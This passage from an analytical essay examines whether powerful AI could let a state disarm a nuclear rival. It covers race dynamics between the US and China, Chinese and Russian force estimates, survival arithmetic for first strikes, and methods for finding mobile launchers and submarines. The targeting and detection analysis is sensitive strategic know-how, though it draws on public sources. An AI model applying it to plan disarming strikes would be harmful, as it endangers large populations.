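- If powerful AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, a democratic lead threatens China's and Russia's.
- If it cannot, the democracies' own deterrents protect them from an autocracy that leads in AI, and the race is less urgent.

If AI can take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, Goldstein and Salib expect that the first country to develop such AI could demand tribute from others or annex large parts of the world. They also expect that its rivals would take dangerous steps to avoid losing their ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), count this as a reason not to race, and add that the mere impression that an adversary could locate a country's weapons might undermine deterrence.

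Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They still think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the alternative was to let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

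How Beijing sees a democratic lead therefore matters a great deal. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines the related argument that China would sabotage American data centres if the United States were about to develop superintelligence alone. One premise is that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney thinks this premise is about 70 per cent likely to be true. The only reason he lists against it is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, and might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

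Delaney doubts that a promise by the United States not to abuse its advantage would bind it once it had that advantage, when other countries would have lost the means to enforce the promise. He suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard, but he thinks it may not want to restrict itself that much. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another. The criticism is fair with regard to nuclear forces, since Chinese planners have as much reason to worry about American AI as Amodei has to worry about China's.

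If AI cannot protect a country from nuclear retaliation, coming second in AI is less dangerous. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. Fearon likewise sees less reason for an all-out race, or for attacking a rival's AI programme, if nuclear weapons still deter attack.

The dilemma does not prove that a democratic lead would be a mistake. Someone could coherently accept that American AI might endanger China's deterrent and still prefer that to Chinese AI endangering America's, because they think a democracy is less likely to abuse the advantage. But they would also have to accept the danger of what China might do to protect its deterrent. It is inconsistent to assume, without further argument, that Chinese AI could defeat American retaliation but American AI would leave China's deterrent intact.

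There might be a further argument, however, because nuclear forces differ. Britain relies on submarines alone, so a breakthrough in finding submarines could undo its deterrent while leaving Russia's mobile launchers hidden. American submarines have direct access to vast areas of ocean. Soviet ones often had to pass through narrow waters where, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the US Navy became fairly good at tracking them. The same AI could therefore threaten one country's ability to retaliate much more than another's. The symmetry argument holds only approximately, and anyone who relies on it has to look at the weapons on each side.

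### How far the replies work

Amodei replies that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, which is a good argument for precaution. If a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI could disarm it, and that being disarmed would be a loss of 100 units, it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 10 units to remove the danger.

The same 10 per cent chance is almost useless to a government that wants to coerce its rival. By the formula above, with D at 100 and I at 1, a first strike with a 10 per cent chance of success would make sense only for a gain worth 910, about nine times the damage from the nuclear war it would probably start. Threatening to strike is less dangerous than striking, but a rival who knows the odds has little reason to give in. Uncertainty can therefore justify securing the democracies' deterrents, and perhaps also trying to avoid falling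 far behind China, but not a plan that works only if AI can disarm China.

Fearon thinks even precaution needs some limit on the abilities people imagine AI having. He compares arguments about AI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. One person supposes that AI could hack a country's nuclear command system, and another replies that the country could cut the system off from outside networks. The first then supposes that AI could brainwash the operators. If people may assume AI has any ability the laws of physics allow, no defence is good enough. Racing to build it makes little sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

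Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon in a different dispute, about whether superintelligence might escape human control. They point out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is also a reason not to put the chance of a successful disarming strike at zero, but it doesn't make the chance high. China can reason from the same uncertainty, and a modest chance that American AI could disarm it would justify building more missiles or trying to sabotage American data centres. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China for sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

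Amodei's worry about conquest through surveillance and propaganda avoids the dilemma, because the victim's nuclear weapons might work perfectly and still be no help. The logic is sound, but it is doubtful that AI could do this to a whole foreign population. AI is already persuasive, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But an AI could be more persuasive than an expert and still be far from able to bring a country under foreign control.

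Fearon calls it "fanciful" that AI could quickly get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects more scepticism and division instead, which social media has already encouraged. Scepticism and division could do a country great harm without giving anyone else control of it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states have had very mixed results at best when using information or cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents. Those operations did not use powerful AI, so their record is only weak evidence about the future.

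Even if such a takeover were possible, it would be a strange reason to seek military superiority, since better drones and missiles would not stop it either. A country would need secure networks and AI good enough to detect the campaign. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could provide such countermeasures. If he is right, democracies have a reason to keep up with China.

Democracies could use the same methods. Amodei wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and AI might help them do so without first defeating missiles. This may be the most plausible way for an AI lead to affect what happens inside China while China can still retaliate. It would also be dangerous, because a government that discovered the campaign might see it as an attempt at regime change.

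The most convincing reply concerns countries without nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib say that the loser of the race could still defend itself, but they mean only that the United States could defend its own territory. They accept that it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and they note that its nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. In proxy wars between nuclear powers, they write, the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win, and a country with a large AI advantage might start many more such wars. A Chinese lead could therefore be disastrous for Taiwan even if every American submarine stayed hidden. Japan is better placed because it has an American promise of nuclear protection, although that promise is doubtful.

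This reply makes the race urgent again, but for a narrower purpose than in Amodei's 2024 strategy. It gives democracies a reason to have AI good enough to help threatened countries defend themselves. It does not show that democracies could force anything on Beijing, which could raise the nuclear risk even while losing a conventional war over Taiwan.

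## What a disarming strike on China or Russia would have to destroy

Whether AI could take away a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate depends on which weapons the rival has and where they are. China and Russia each have about 300 or more armed intercontinental missiles on land, and others at sea. A disarming strike would have to destroy or disable nearly all of them before their crews could fire.

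The most detailed public counts come from the Nuclear Notebook, which researchers at the Federation of American Scientists compile from satellite images, government statements and old treaty data. The figures are estimates, and they are less certain for China than for Russia.

### China's growing force

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, up from about 290 in 2019 (Zhang, *China's Nuclear Buildup*, 2026). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although its 2025 report also said that production had slowed. Even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

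*Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) counts 475 Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. Of these, 343 are silos and 132 are mobile launchers. China has been building 320 of the silos in three desert fields since 2020. The silos in each field are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each silo.

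Nobody outside the Chinese and perhaps the American government knows how many of the new silos hold missiles. SIPRI says hundreds do, and the Pentagon says more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they accept that it may have happened unobserved. An attacker who could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to hit them all.

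China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a mobile missile that can reach Guam but not the American mainland. Perhaps a third have a nuclear role. A strike meant to protect Guam or Japan would have to target all 300 or so, because the nuclear and conventional launchers look much alike.

China's six ballistic-missile submarines carry 12 missiles each. They are noisy by American and Russian standards, and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where China would probably protect some of the submarines in wartime. They are also often in port. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed four at their base and the other two at a shipyard. The rest of the force is about 20 bombers, which lack intercontinental range.

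In peacetime, China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from the missiles, though Kristensen and Korda (*World nuclear forces*, 2026) think it may have deployed up to 34 of them. If a threat develops, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can raise the alert in stages and release warheads to the missile units. China is also building the means to launch on warning, and had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025.

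### Russia's larger and readier force

Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). About 1,796 of these are on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. Russia keeps the missiles in its silos and on its submarines ready to launch within minutes, which China does not normally do.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 324 armed intercontinental missiles on land, 198 of them mobile. Most of the mobile missiles carry three warheads. Russia has 13 ballistic-missile submarines, about two of which are usually in maintenance. A typical armed submarine has 16 missiles with four warheads each, for a total of 64.

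| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | about 620 | about 4,400 |
| Warheads deployed | perhaps 34 | about 1,796 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 343, not all loaded | 126 |
| Mobile intercontinental launchers | 132 | 198 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 6, with 72 missiles | 13, with 208 missiles |
| Nuclear-capable long-range bombers | about 20 | about 60 |

Bombers are the easiest part of either force to destroy. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack five Russian air bases and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers. This is the closest real example of the drone sabotage that Aschenbrenner imagines, and Ukraine did it without superintelligence. But the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields, so the attack is little evidence that drones could destroy missiles protected by concrete or carried on submarines. Russia has since concentrated most of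 its Tu-95s at a base in the far east and dispersed its other long-range bombers.

The last treaty limiting these forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russia promised to stay within the limits as long as the United States did. If Russia abandoned the limits, it could load up to 60 per cent more warheads onto its existing launchers. Bombers would take hours or days to load, submarines months and land-based missiles several years. A disarming strike would then have to destroy the same number of launchers, but each one it missed could do more harm.

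### Six requirements at once

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker would have to achieve together:

- **Suppress launch on warning.** The attacker must strike before the victim can react, or else disable or confuse its warning system. A missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply.
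- **Locate and destroy the submarines.** The attacker must know where each one is at the moment of the strike and sink them all within minutes.
- **Locate and destroy the mobile launchers.** They are easy to destroy, but only if the attacker's information about their position is current.
- **Destroy the silos.** Their positions are known, but each needs almost a direct hit, ideally from a nuclear weapon.
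- **Stop the missiles that survive.** Better missile defence means the strike itself can be less thorough.
- **Overcome the nuclear taboo.** Leaders have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when they had a military reason to, and fallout from a Cold War counterforce attack could have killed tens of millions of people.

Pimpale argues that meeting these requirements is physically possible but has been too expensive. AI could therefore make them easier to meet by making satellites, underwater drones and interceptors much less expensive to design and build. The first five requirements are technical, while the sixth is political. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to weaken the sixth, because they could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands.

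Missile defence can make up for a few missed launchers, but very little can make up for a failure to suppress launch on warning. Russia has about 330 deployed warheads in silos. Even a 10 per cent chance that its leaders recognized the attack in time and launched those missiles would mean an expected retaliation of 33 warheads from the silos alone. Attacking the warning system could also start the war early, since Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use in response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate.

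In an earlier and longer essay, Pimpale concludes that the most feasible disarming strike is a surprise attack in peacetime. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker can find them as easily as silos, and have only a few submarines at sea. China looks especially exposed because so few of its missiles have warheads on them. If 34 warheads were ready to fire and an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have about a 71 per cent chance of destroying them all.

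But that would still leave the warheads in storage. China keeps many of them in a hardened facility in the Qinling mountains and others at regional sites, and it could later move any that survived to its remaining launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack is more likely to follow a period of tension or conventional fighting, which would give China time to fit warheads to missiles and disperse them. They write that no adversary could then prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, given launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. They do not model this and are judging by the means that exist today, but their judgement shows how much the attacker's chances depend on catching China unprepared.

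This makes a disarming capability hard to use as leverage. Pimpale distinguishes between hiding the preparations until the strike and displaying them so that the rival gives in without a war. A capability the rival doesn't know about cannot frighten it. If the attacker displays the capability, the rival can disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and work on countermeasures, all of which would make its forces harder to destroy. Amodei's 2024 strategy depends on frightening adversaries, so it would need a capability that works even after they know about it.

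### The survival arithmetic

Suppose the victim has n launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability p. The expected number of survivors is n(1 − p). If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is pⁿ.

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, two will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

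The table below applies the same calculation to current forces. For China, it counts only the roughly 305 land-based intercontinental launchers that seem to have warheads assigned to them, and assumes that a crisis has given China time to fit those warheads. For North Korea, it assumes one launcher for each of the roughly 60 warheads SIPRI thinks the country has assembled. Each cell gives the average number of surviving launchers, with the chance that none survives in brackets.

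| Launchers | 95% destroyed | 99% destroyed | 99.9% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 60 | 3 (5%) | 0.6 (55%) | 0.06 (94%) |
| China, 305 | 15 (under 0.01%) | 3 (5%) | 0.3 (74%) |
| Russia, 324 | 16 (under 0.01%) | 3 (4%) | 0.3 (72%) |

Even against North Korea, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each armed launcher would have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has enough material for at least 30 more warheads, so the attacker's odds will probably get worse. Against China or Russia, the same success rate would make some retaliation almost certain, and the table leaves out all submarines and bombers.

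China's odds of retaliating should also improve as it fills its silos. If it completes the silos now under construction, puts a missile in each and keeps its present mobile force, it will have about 500 armed intercontinental launchers. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, five would survive on average and the chance of destroying them all would fall below 1 per cent.

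An attacker's success rate would differ greatly between silos and mobile launchers, so a single rate for both is misleading. An attacker can make up for unreliable or inaccurate warheads by sending more than one at each silo. If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 96 per cent chance and three have just over 99 per cent, provided that they fail independently. But sending three at each of China's 343 silos would take 1,029 warheads, about two-thirds of the deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States, and many of them would land on empty silos.

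Extra warheads help much less against a mobile launcher whose position the attacker doesn't know. If the attacker destroyed 99 per cent of the silo missiles but only 90 per cent of the mobile ones, about 15 Chinese launchers would survive with roughly 21 warheads, and 21 Russian launchers with about 59 warheads. Nearly all the survivors would be mobile, so an AI lead would have to improve the search for mobile launchers far more than the accuracy of the attacker's missiles.

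Submarines make the average even less informative. If Russia had three armed submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each before it fired, the chance of sinking all three would be 86 per cent. In the other 14 per cent of cases, at least one submarine would survive to fire. If it were a typical submarine, the attacker would face at least 64 warheads, minus any that missile defence stopped.

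### When one fault affects many weapons

The formula pⁿ assumes that failures are independent, but in a real attack many would not be. Weapons of the same type share software, components and maintenance crews. An error in how an AI system recognizes mobile launchers would probably recur at every garrison with the same kind of shelter, and thick cloud could block optical satellites' view of a whole region. A leaked plan or an early explosion could alert every missile unit at once.

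Suppose instead that a strike on the same 200 launchers has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 5 per cent chance of a common fault that leaves 40 intact. On average, two launchers still survive and the success rate is still 99 per cent. But the chance of complete success has risen from 13 per cent to 95 per cent, while the bad outcome is now 40 surviving launchers.

Shared faults therefore don't always make a first strike less attractive. A leader who thought two surviving missiles would be as intolerable as 40 should prefer the second case, because it avoids retaliation far more often. But the leader would have to know that the chance of a shared fault was 5 per cent rather than 30. Testing weapons one at a time can show how often a single weapon fails, but it reveals much less about faults that would appear only when thousands of weapons, satellites and communication links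 had to work together for the first time.

The target's weapons can also share faults. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would not let missiles launch effectively. Kristensen and colleagues later saw covers over more than 30 silos at one field, and they think the covers hid repairs. An attacker who knew of such a fault might have had a brief opportunity against a whole group of missiles, but could not have relied on China to leave the fault unrepaired.

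### What published models found

Hopes of a disarming strike predate AI. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. By the arithmetic above, a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all would have required about 99.95 per cent reliability against each silo. The Soviet Union also had nuclear-armed submarines.

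The best-known public model is in Lieber and Press's *The End of MAD?* (2006), which simulated an American surprise attack on Russia, whose forces had decayed badly after the Cold War. It assumed that Russia was at its peacetime level of alert, with its mobile missiles mostly in garrison and very few submarines at sea. The simulated attack destroyed all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. It still did so when American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate, or only 70 per cent reliable, or when Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

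Those checks varied weapon performance, but the result depended at least as much on surprise. If Russia had dispersed its mobile launchers and sent submarines to sea, the attacker would have had to find them before striking. Russia has since fielded 180 mobile Yars missiles and eight Borei-class submarines. The model is good evidence that a force weakened by deep cuts and neglect can become vulnerable while it still has thousands of warheads, but it does not describe Russia in 2026.

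In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press calculated that improved accuracy had raised the chance of a warhead from an American land-based missile destroying a hardened silo from about 54 per cent in 1985 to about 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9 per cent to about 80 per cent. They also argued that better sensors were making mobile forces easier to find. These gains came almost entirely without modern AI, so a state cannot assume that its deterrent will stay safe if AI progress slows.

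*Living with Uncertainty* (2020), by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, applies a simpler exchange model to hypothetical first strikes on China by the Soviet Union and later by the United States. Wu found that Chinese retaliation had been far from assured, and he argues that China relied on its enemies' uncertainty about whether they could destroy every weapon. Such uncertainty protects a country less well than a secure second strike does. It may also be the form of protection most exposed to AI, because better surveillance could reduce the uncertainty without any improvement in weapons. China's force has grown a great deal since the period Wu studied.

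In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter asked the more modest question of whether the United States should try to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war. They advised against it, arguing that China was modernizing its forces and could probably defeat the effort, and that the attempt would add little deterrence while increasing the pressure to escalate in a crisis. Their case rests partly on the relative cost of hiding and finding weapons, which Pimpale thinks AI could change.

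The models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different cases. Lieber and Press assumed a surprise attack and found that it could succeed against a weak and unready force. Glaser and Fetter considered a rival that would keep responding over many years. None of the models includes an attacker with the kind of AI that Aschenbrenner or Amodei describes, or the Chinese force of 2026, with its hundreds of new silos.

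### How much retaliation is enough

A disarming strike does not have to be perfect if the attacking government is prepared to absorb some missiles in return, and its odds of success rise sharply with the number that government would accept. If the strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of China's land-based launchers, the chance that none survives is 5 per cent, the chance that two or fewer survive is 41 per cent, and the chance that five or fewer survive is 91 per cent.

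Governments and strategists have disagreed widely about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. In the 1960s the American defence secretary Robert McNamara wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real political leaders, unlike planners, would consider a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities a disaster beyond history.

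Mao's view was closer to Bundy's. Zhang reports that in 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. In the 1980s, China's leaders judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building. Zhang attributes the present buildup mainly to fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China with too little to retaliate with. On this reading, China is building more because it has lost confidence that a small force would deliver enough warheads, not because it has raised its estimate of how many must arrive.

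McNamara's figures were partly a way of deciding how many weapons to buy, so a force that met them could be far larger than deterrence requires. Bundy's account fits better with how Kennedy behaved over Cuba. But both men were describing leaders who could leave things as they were. Pimpale notes that a country already at war, or an authoritarian government, may be more willing to lose a city or two. A leader who expected to lose a nuclear war anyway might accept many more losses in order to strike first.

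If Pimpale is right about authoritarian governments, the same AI capability would be less useful to a democracy than to its rival. An American president would consider a first strike only if it could come closer to destroying every enemy nuclear weapon, and Chinese planners would know this. The difference is speculative because no government of either kind has faced the choice, and Chinese planners might not want to rely on American reluctance for their country's survival.

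### Trusting a strike that nobody has tested

An attacker would have to estimate the success rate that the arithmetic so far has taken as given. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon works at least 99 per cent of the time, engineers need about 300 realistic tests without a failure. For 99.9 per cent reliability, they need about 3,000. They could run that many tests on a cheap drone or a piece of software, but not on a nuclear missile, and nobody could run even one realistic test of the complete attack.

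New weapons often perform worse than planned. Russian officials said in 2023 that work on the Sarmat, their new heavy missile, was practically complete. A test in September 2024 failed catastrophically and badly damaged its silo, and the missile did not fly successfully again until May 2026. Kristensen and colleagues add that Russian weapons have done much worse in Ukraine than experts had expected. AI could catch many design errors in simulation, but a simulation of a disarming strike would also have to predict how the other side's crews, commanders and leaders would behave under attack.

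The attacker must also have an accurate target list. American intelligence has often been wrong about the size of China's arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that it could exceed 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the figure in the low 200s. Overestimates like these would only have wasted an attacker's warheads, but an underestimate would leave some launchers off the target list, and those would survive the strike.

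Intelligence has improved since then, and AI could improve it much further by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and records of truck movements. An AI system might estimate that a strike would destroy 99.9 per cent of the launchers, but the president would still have to decide whether to trust that figure. If the data omitted even one hidden brigade or submarine, the president would discover the mistake only after its missiles had been launched at American cities.

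## Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines survive because an attacker does not know where they are. Searching for them matters mainly after their owner has dispersed them in a crisis, or for the few submarines that are always at sea.

AI would help more with finding mobile missiles than submarines. A mobile launcher is a large truck that radar and cameras can detect from orbit, and much of the technology for finding it already exists. Submarines are harder to detect because water blocks nearly every signal except sound.

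### Mobile launchers

Flying drones over China or Russia in peacetime would violate their airspace, so an attacker would rely mainly on satellites. The most useful ones carry synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected along the satellite's orbit and works at night and through cloud. Most radar satellites used to be unable to image moving objects, but according to Pimpale, better signal processing now lets even commercial ones pick out a moving truck. At present, a radar satellite passes over a given region about every 30 minutes.

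If a launcher drives at 40 km/h, then 15 minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere within 10 km, a circle of about 314 square km. After 30 minutes the circle covers about 1,257 square km. For a speed v and a time t since the last sighting, the area is

A = π(vt)²,

so doubling either the speed or the time quadruples the area. This is why Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, listed faster launchers among the low-tech ways to make a first strike much harder.

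The size of the circle matters because most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. If one warhead would destroy any launcher in an area of 30 square km, the attacker would need at least 11 warheads to cover the 15-minute circle and 42 to cover the 30-minute one. Even at 11 warheads per launcher, destroying China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers would take 1,452 warheads, nearly all of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy.

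Roads and terrain narrow the search. If the launcher has to stay on paved roads and the satellite last detected it where two of them cross, after 15 minutes it is somewhere on 40 km of road, which about seven warheads could cover. An AI system that had learned which roads and shelters the crews prefer might narrow the search much further.

Even under constant surveillance, a launcher could move before a weapon arrived. During a ten-minute flight, the launcher could drive nearly 7 km in any direction, so it could end up anywhere within an area of about 140 square km. The attacker would have to predict where the launcher was going or redirect the weapon in flight.

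The United States and China are both working towards continuous radar coverage from satellites. The American system, due to begin launching in 2028, will replace an aircraft whose radar could already distinguish tanks from trucks. Pimpale thinks either country could build such a constellation today without any AI advantage.

AI would help more with analyzing the images. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects far more data than its analysts can study. An AI system could learn to recognize China's launchers from the many pictures taken when China paraded them through Beijing. Suppose 100,000 heavy trucks use the roads in the patrol areas, and the system mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher. It would raise 100 false alarms alongside about 130 real launchers, few enough for the attacker to check with other sensors.

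Published studies disagree about how well radar can track mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a radar satellite constellation the United States was then proposing could persistently track launchers for China's DF-31 missile. Li also concluded, however, that the launchers might not survive a nuclear attack anyway, because the American arsenal was so large. By contrast, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that technology for finding mobile missiles was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces.

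Some of this confidence may come from treating radar as one all-purpose sensor. *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a research proposal that the Stanton Foundation published as a model for applicants, notes that space radar has three modes, each with its own limits. One mode detects only moving targets, so a launcher can avoid detection by stopping. Another has a narrow field of view. According to the proposal, neglecting these limits has led to overestimates of what the sensors can do.

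A state can also hide its launchers quite cheaply. While there are few satellites, crews can shelter when one passes over and drive between passes. Radar satellites view the ground at an angle, so launchers can hide behind mountains. Elsewhere, a state could cover its patrol roads with metal mesh fine enough to block radar, like the mesh in a microwave oven's door. Ukraine has built mesh tunnels over roads to stop drones.

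Cameras can see through mesh, so the defender would add opaque fabric. The attacker might then use satellite lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking from the tunnel, and the defender could respond with electric launchers or sealed tunnels. Pimpale thinks a state could put up the mesh and fabric within months, but the later defenses would be expensive. They would also confine the launchers to a fixed network of tunnels, like the shelters the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

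Decoys work against all of these sensors. If each of China's 132 launchers travelled with four convincing imitations, the attacker would have 660 vehicles to track and possibly destroy. Lalwani added in the same 80,000 Hours interview that in a crisis a state might attack the satellites, which would be provocative but would open gaps in coverage.

Pimpale considers mobile launchers easier to find than submarines, and this seems right. But a capable attacker would have its best chance before the defender had built tunnels and decoys, which don't require advanced AI.

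### Why water hides submarines

Dissolved salt makes seawater conduct electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, including radar, within a very short distance. Light travels further, but water absorbs and scatters it too, and little returns from below about 200 metres. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres, which is why navies have hunted submarines mainly by listening.

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Navies arrange many hydrophones in a long line, called an array, and compare when a sound reaches each one to work out its direction and filter out some of the noise from elsewhere. A single array doesn't directly measure how far away the sound is, so to estimate the distance the listener has to move and take more bearings or compare bearings with another array's.

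*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), the most detailed recent public study, reports Chinese estimates of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait. The strait is about 250 km wide and connects the East China Sea to the Pacific.

| | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

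The ranges vary so much because background noise and the loss of sound in the sea vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise differs by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off the island of Hainan, where China bases its missile submarines, a small change of direction can alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Stefanick notes that such variations can reduce detection range more than decades of work on making submarines quieter have.

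Modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. A navy can find a quiet submarine with active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 km. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so it has time to leave.

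Several other methods do not rely on sound:

- **Magnetism.** A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and ordinary detectors can pick this up from about 1 km. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. There are claims of 6 km for superconducting detectors, including one that China developed in 2017.
- **Wakes.** A moving submarine stirs and warms the water behind it, and the disturbance sometimes reaches the surface, where radar can detect it. Chinese simulations found that the chance of detection drops dramatically if the submarine is deep or slow, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines can usually patrol slowly.
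- **Lasers.** A satellite can shine a laser into the sea and look for light reflected from a hull. Pimpale says this works to a depth of about 200 metres, and that China is trying to reach 500. It does not work through cloud, which covers 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.
- **Neutrinos.** A submarine's reactor emits about 10¹⁸ of these particles every second, and no shielding can stop them. They also pass through nearly every detector. One of the best-known detectors holds 50,000 tons of water. Researchers recently detected neutrinos from a reactor with a target of only 3 kg, and Pimpale hopes that much smaller detectors will follow, but calls the idea speculative.

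Because the magnetic distortion fades quickly with distance, even a much better magnetic detector would cover only a small patch of sea. If each detector had a range of 6 km, an attacker would need more than 26,000 to cover 3 million square km, about the area where Stefanick expects China's missile submarines to patrol. An economy with robot factories could probably build that many, but placing them in waters that the Chinese navy controls, and keeping them there, would be much harder.

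Pimpale notes that an attacker could deal with cloud by choosing which day to strike. If five submarines were in separate areas, each with a 40 per cent chance of clear sky and independent weather, all five areas would be clear on about 1 per cent of days, or roughly four days a year. The attacker would have to be ready to strike at short notice, and none of the five submarines could be too deep for the laser.

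### How long a search takes

A submarine moves much more slowly than a truck but can stay out of contact much longer, and it can go in any direction because it doesn't need roads. At 5 knots, or about 9 km/h, it travels 222 km in a day, so it could then be anywhere within a circle of about 155,000 square km around its last known position.

Stefanick modelled a search under conditions that strongly favour the attacker. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square km of sea, each in its own area, and the attacker knows the boundaries of the areas. It sends two attack submarines into each area to hunt the missile submarine there. They search unopposed at 10 km/h, always detect a missile submarine within 10 km and never raise a false alarm.

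If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take about 63 days. If they move, they can slip into water that the attacker has already searched, and the chance of finding a given submarine by time t is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the 63 days that a complete sweep would take. The chance never reaches 100 per cent. It takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent for each submarine, and even then the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent. After 60 days it is about 10 per cent.

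The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to improve the search. If AI doubled the distance at which the attacker could detect a submarine, T would fall to about 31 days, and the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to about 45 per cent. But a disarming strike has to be much faster. For a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine within a single day, the attacker would have to search at nearly 190 times the original rate. It would also have to keep following each submarine it found until it had found the rest.

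An attacker can avoid most of this search by following each submarine from port. Stefanick considers this the most plausible method, but the attacker must commit its attack submarines before a crisis begins. The United States had only 50 in 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would need many of them to sink Chinese ships and protect its own carriers.

### False alarms

Real sensors also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections when a few submarines are spread across a large ocean. Suppose an attacker divides 3 million square km of sea containing five submarines into 30,000 squares, each 10 km by 10 km. On each sweep, its sensors detect 95 per cent of the submarines and falsely report a submarine in 1 per cent of the empty squares. A sweep then produces about 5 real detections and 300 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are real.

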